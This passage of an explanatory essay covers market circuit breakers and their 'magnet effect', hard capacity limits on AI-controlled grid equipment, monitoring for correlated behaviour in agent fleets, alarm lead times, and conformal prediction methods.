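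Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a trading halt prevents them from selling. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply as prices approach the trigger, making a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model's predictions. This would be endogenous risk, since the safety rule would change how people trade.

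The MWCB Working Group found no such effect at 7% or 13%. On all four days in March 2020, the index fell further after the halt but never reached 13%. WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so they provide little evidence about how investors behave as prices gradually approach a trigger. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same events, in which volatility increased immediately after trading resumed but investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

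China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5%, and closing the market for the day when the fall reached 7%. According to MIT Sloan, the 5% rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. On both days the fall reached 7% soon after trading resumed, and on the second the market closed within half an hour of opening. Wang, Kim and colleagues find in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information.

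The first American halt, in October 1997, had a similar problem. Trading stopped for half an hour when the Dow had fallen 350 points, or about 4.5%. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The Working Group reports that many people believed the low, closely spaced triggers had added to the selling. Together with China's experience, this suggests that a halt does more harm when investors expect a much longer closure to follow.

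An exchange can guarantee a pause in trading but not that buyers will return after it, because even a well-designed halt can't remove the reason for selling. South Korea stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI falls by 8% and 15%, and for the day at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The 8% rule stopped trading on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, when investors sold semiconductor shares because of doubts about spending on AI (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). Another technology sell-off caused a halt on 6 November (The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)).

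### Limits on what a system can do

A physical limit, such as a turnstile that stops admitting people, needs no assumption about behaviour. Designers can similarly limit how much equipment an AI system controls or how much money it can move.

Suppose a grid keeps reserves for a sudden change of 1,800 megawatts. If an AI system controls chargers and batteries that can change demand by at most 1,000 megawatts, the grid can absorb any single command it gives, even if an attacker has taken it over. The operator has to check that the system's software cannot raise this limit. The limit also reduces how much good the system can do in an emergency.

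Even if each system has its own limit, their combined effect must also stay within the reserves. Two 1,000-megawatt systems could each stay within their limits but together exceed the reserves if they acted on the same false price signal. A regulator would need to cap the total or keep enough reserves to cover both at once.

### Monitoring while the system runs

A safety case can also require operators to keep checking its assumptions. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have tested only in certain conditions. If visibility worsens, the car must detect the change and work out what it means for safe driving.

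The most direct sign of rising correlation in a population is that its totals vary more than they would if its members were independent. A few weeks of daily totals can reveal this, but that is far too long to wait if the danger is a single bad day.

Operators can get earlier warning by watching for causes of correlation. They might track how many agents run on the same version of a model, how many rely on the same source of news, or whether requests for help suddenly increase. Waymo added an alert for such increases after the San Francisco power cut. Each of these measures can show that many people or agents are exposed to the same fault, but not how they will react.

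The time available after an alarm depends on how quickly the behaviour spreads. If the number of people acting doubles every d minutes, the alarm sounds at A people and the system fails at C, the time left is:

d × log₂(C/A)

With an alarm at 1,200 people and a limit of 2,000, the operator has about three-quarters of the doubling time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and complete the fallback. That is a little over two days for a disease that doubles every three days, and about seven minutes for a rumour that doubles every ten minutes. A lower alarm level gives the operator more time but causes more false alarms. If the monitor checked the total every minute and sounded at three standard deviations above the mean, it would give about two false alarms a day.

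Sometimes there is no period of growth to detect. The data centres in Virginia disconnected together when their shared rule took effect, and on 16 March 2020 the American market fell past its 7% trigger one second after opening. Only an automatic response is fast enough in such cases. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger then in force, but the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and share prices rebounded within minutes.

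The fallback can be a common shock too. If thousands of trading agents respond to an alarm by selling everything, or thousands of cars respond by stopping where they are, the monitor has caused the kind of coordinated action it was supposed to prevent. Operators therefore need to test the fallback on the whole fleet, and may need to stagger it, as with the car chargers.

### Conformal prediction

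Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to build a prediction interval with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a planner has forecasts and actual totals for 99 days and wants a 95% interval for tomorrow. The planner sorts the 99 errors by size, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low, and takes the 95th smallest. The interval extends that far on either side of tomorrow's forecast.

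The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 daily errors, including tomorrow's, is equally likely. Tomorrow's error then has an equal chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the five largest. This holds even if the forecasting model is poor, though a poor model gives a wide interval.

If each day's total counts as one observation, people's behaviour within a day can be correlated to any degree. This method assumes that days are exchangeable instead of assuming that people are independent, and that assumption fails if a new technology or an epidemic changes how people behave. Small failure probabilities also require long records. An interval that fails at most once in 20,000 days requires data from at least 19,999 past days, or about 55 years.

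In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to cases where the inputs change but people's response to them does not. Suppose cold days made up 1% of the record but will make up 10% of next winter. The planner gives each cold day's error ten times its original weight and reduces the weight of the others slightly. The guarantee still holds if the planner knows the new frequency of cold days and people react to a given temperature as they did before. It doesn't cover a winter colder than any in the record unless the planner accepts an unlimited interval.

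Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that requires no assumption about how conditions change. It widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a success by adjusting the error rate αₜ used at each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, forecasts made every half-hour will miss at most about 6.1% of the time over a year. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if people react to the forecasts, which would invalidate most other statistical guarantees in this field.

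But the guarantee applies to the average over the year, and the misses can come together. Starting from α, the method could miss eleven times in a row, or for five and a half hours on a half-hourly schedule, before its interval widened to cover every possible outcome. The planner would then need enough capacity for everyone to act at once, which is the same requirement as with no assumption about dependence.
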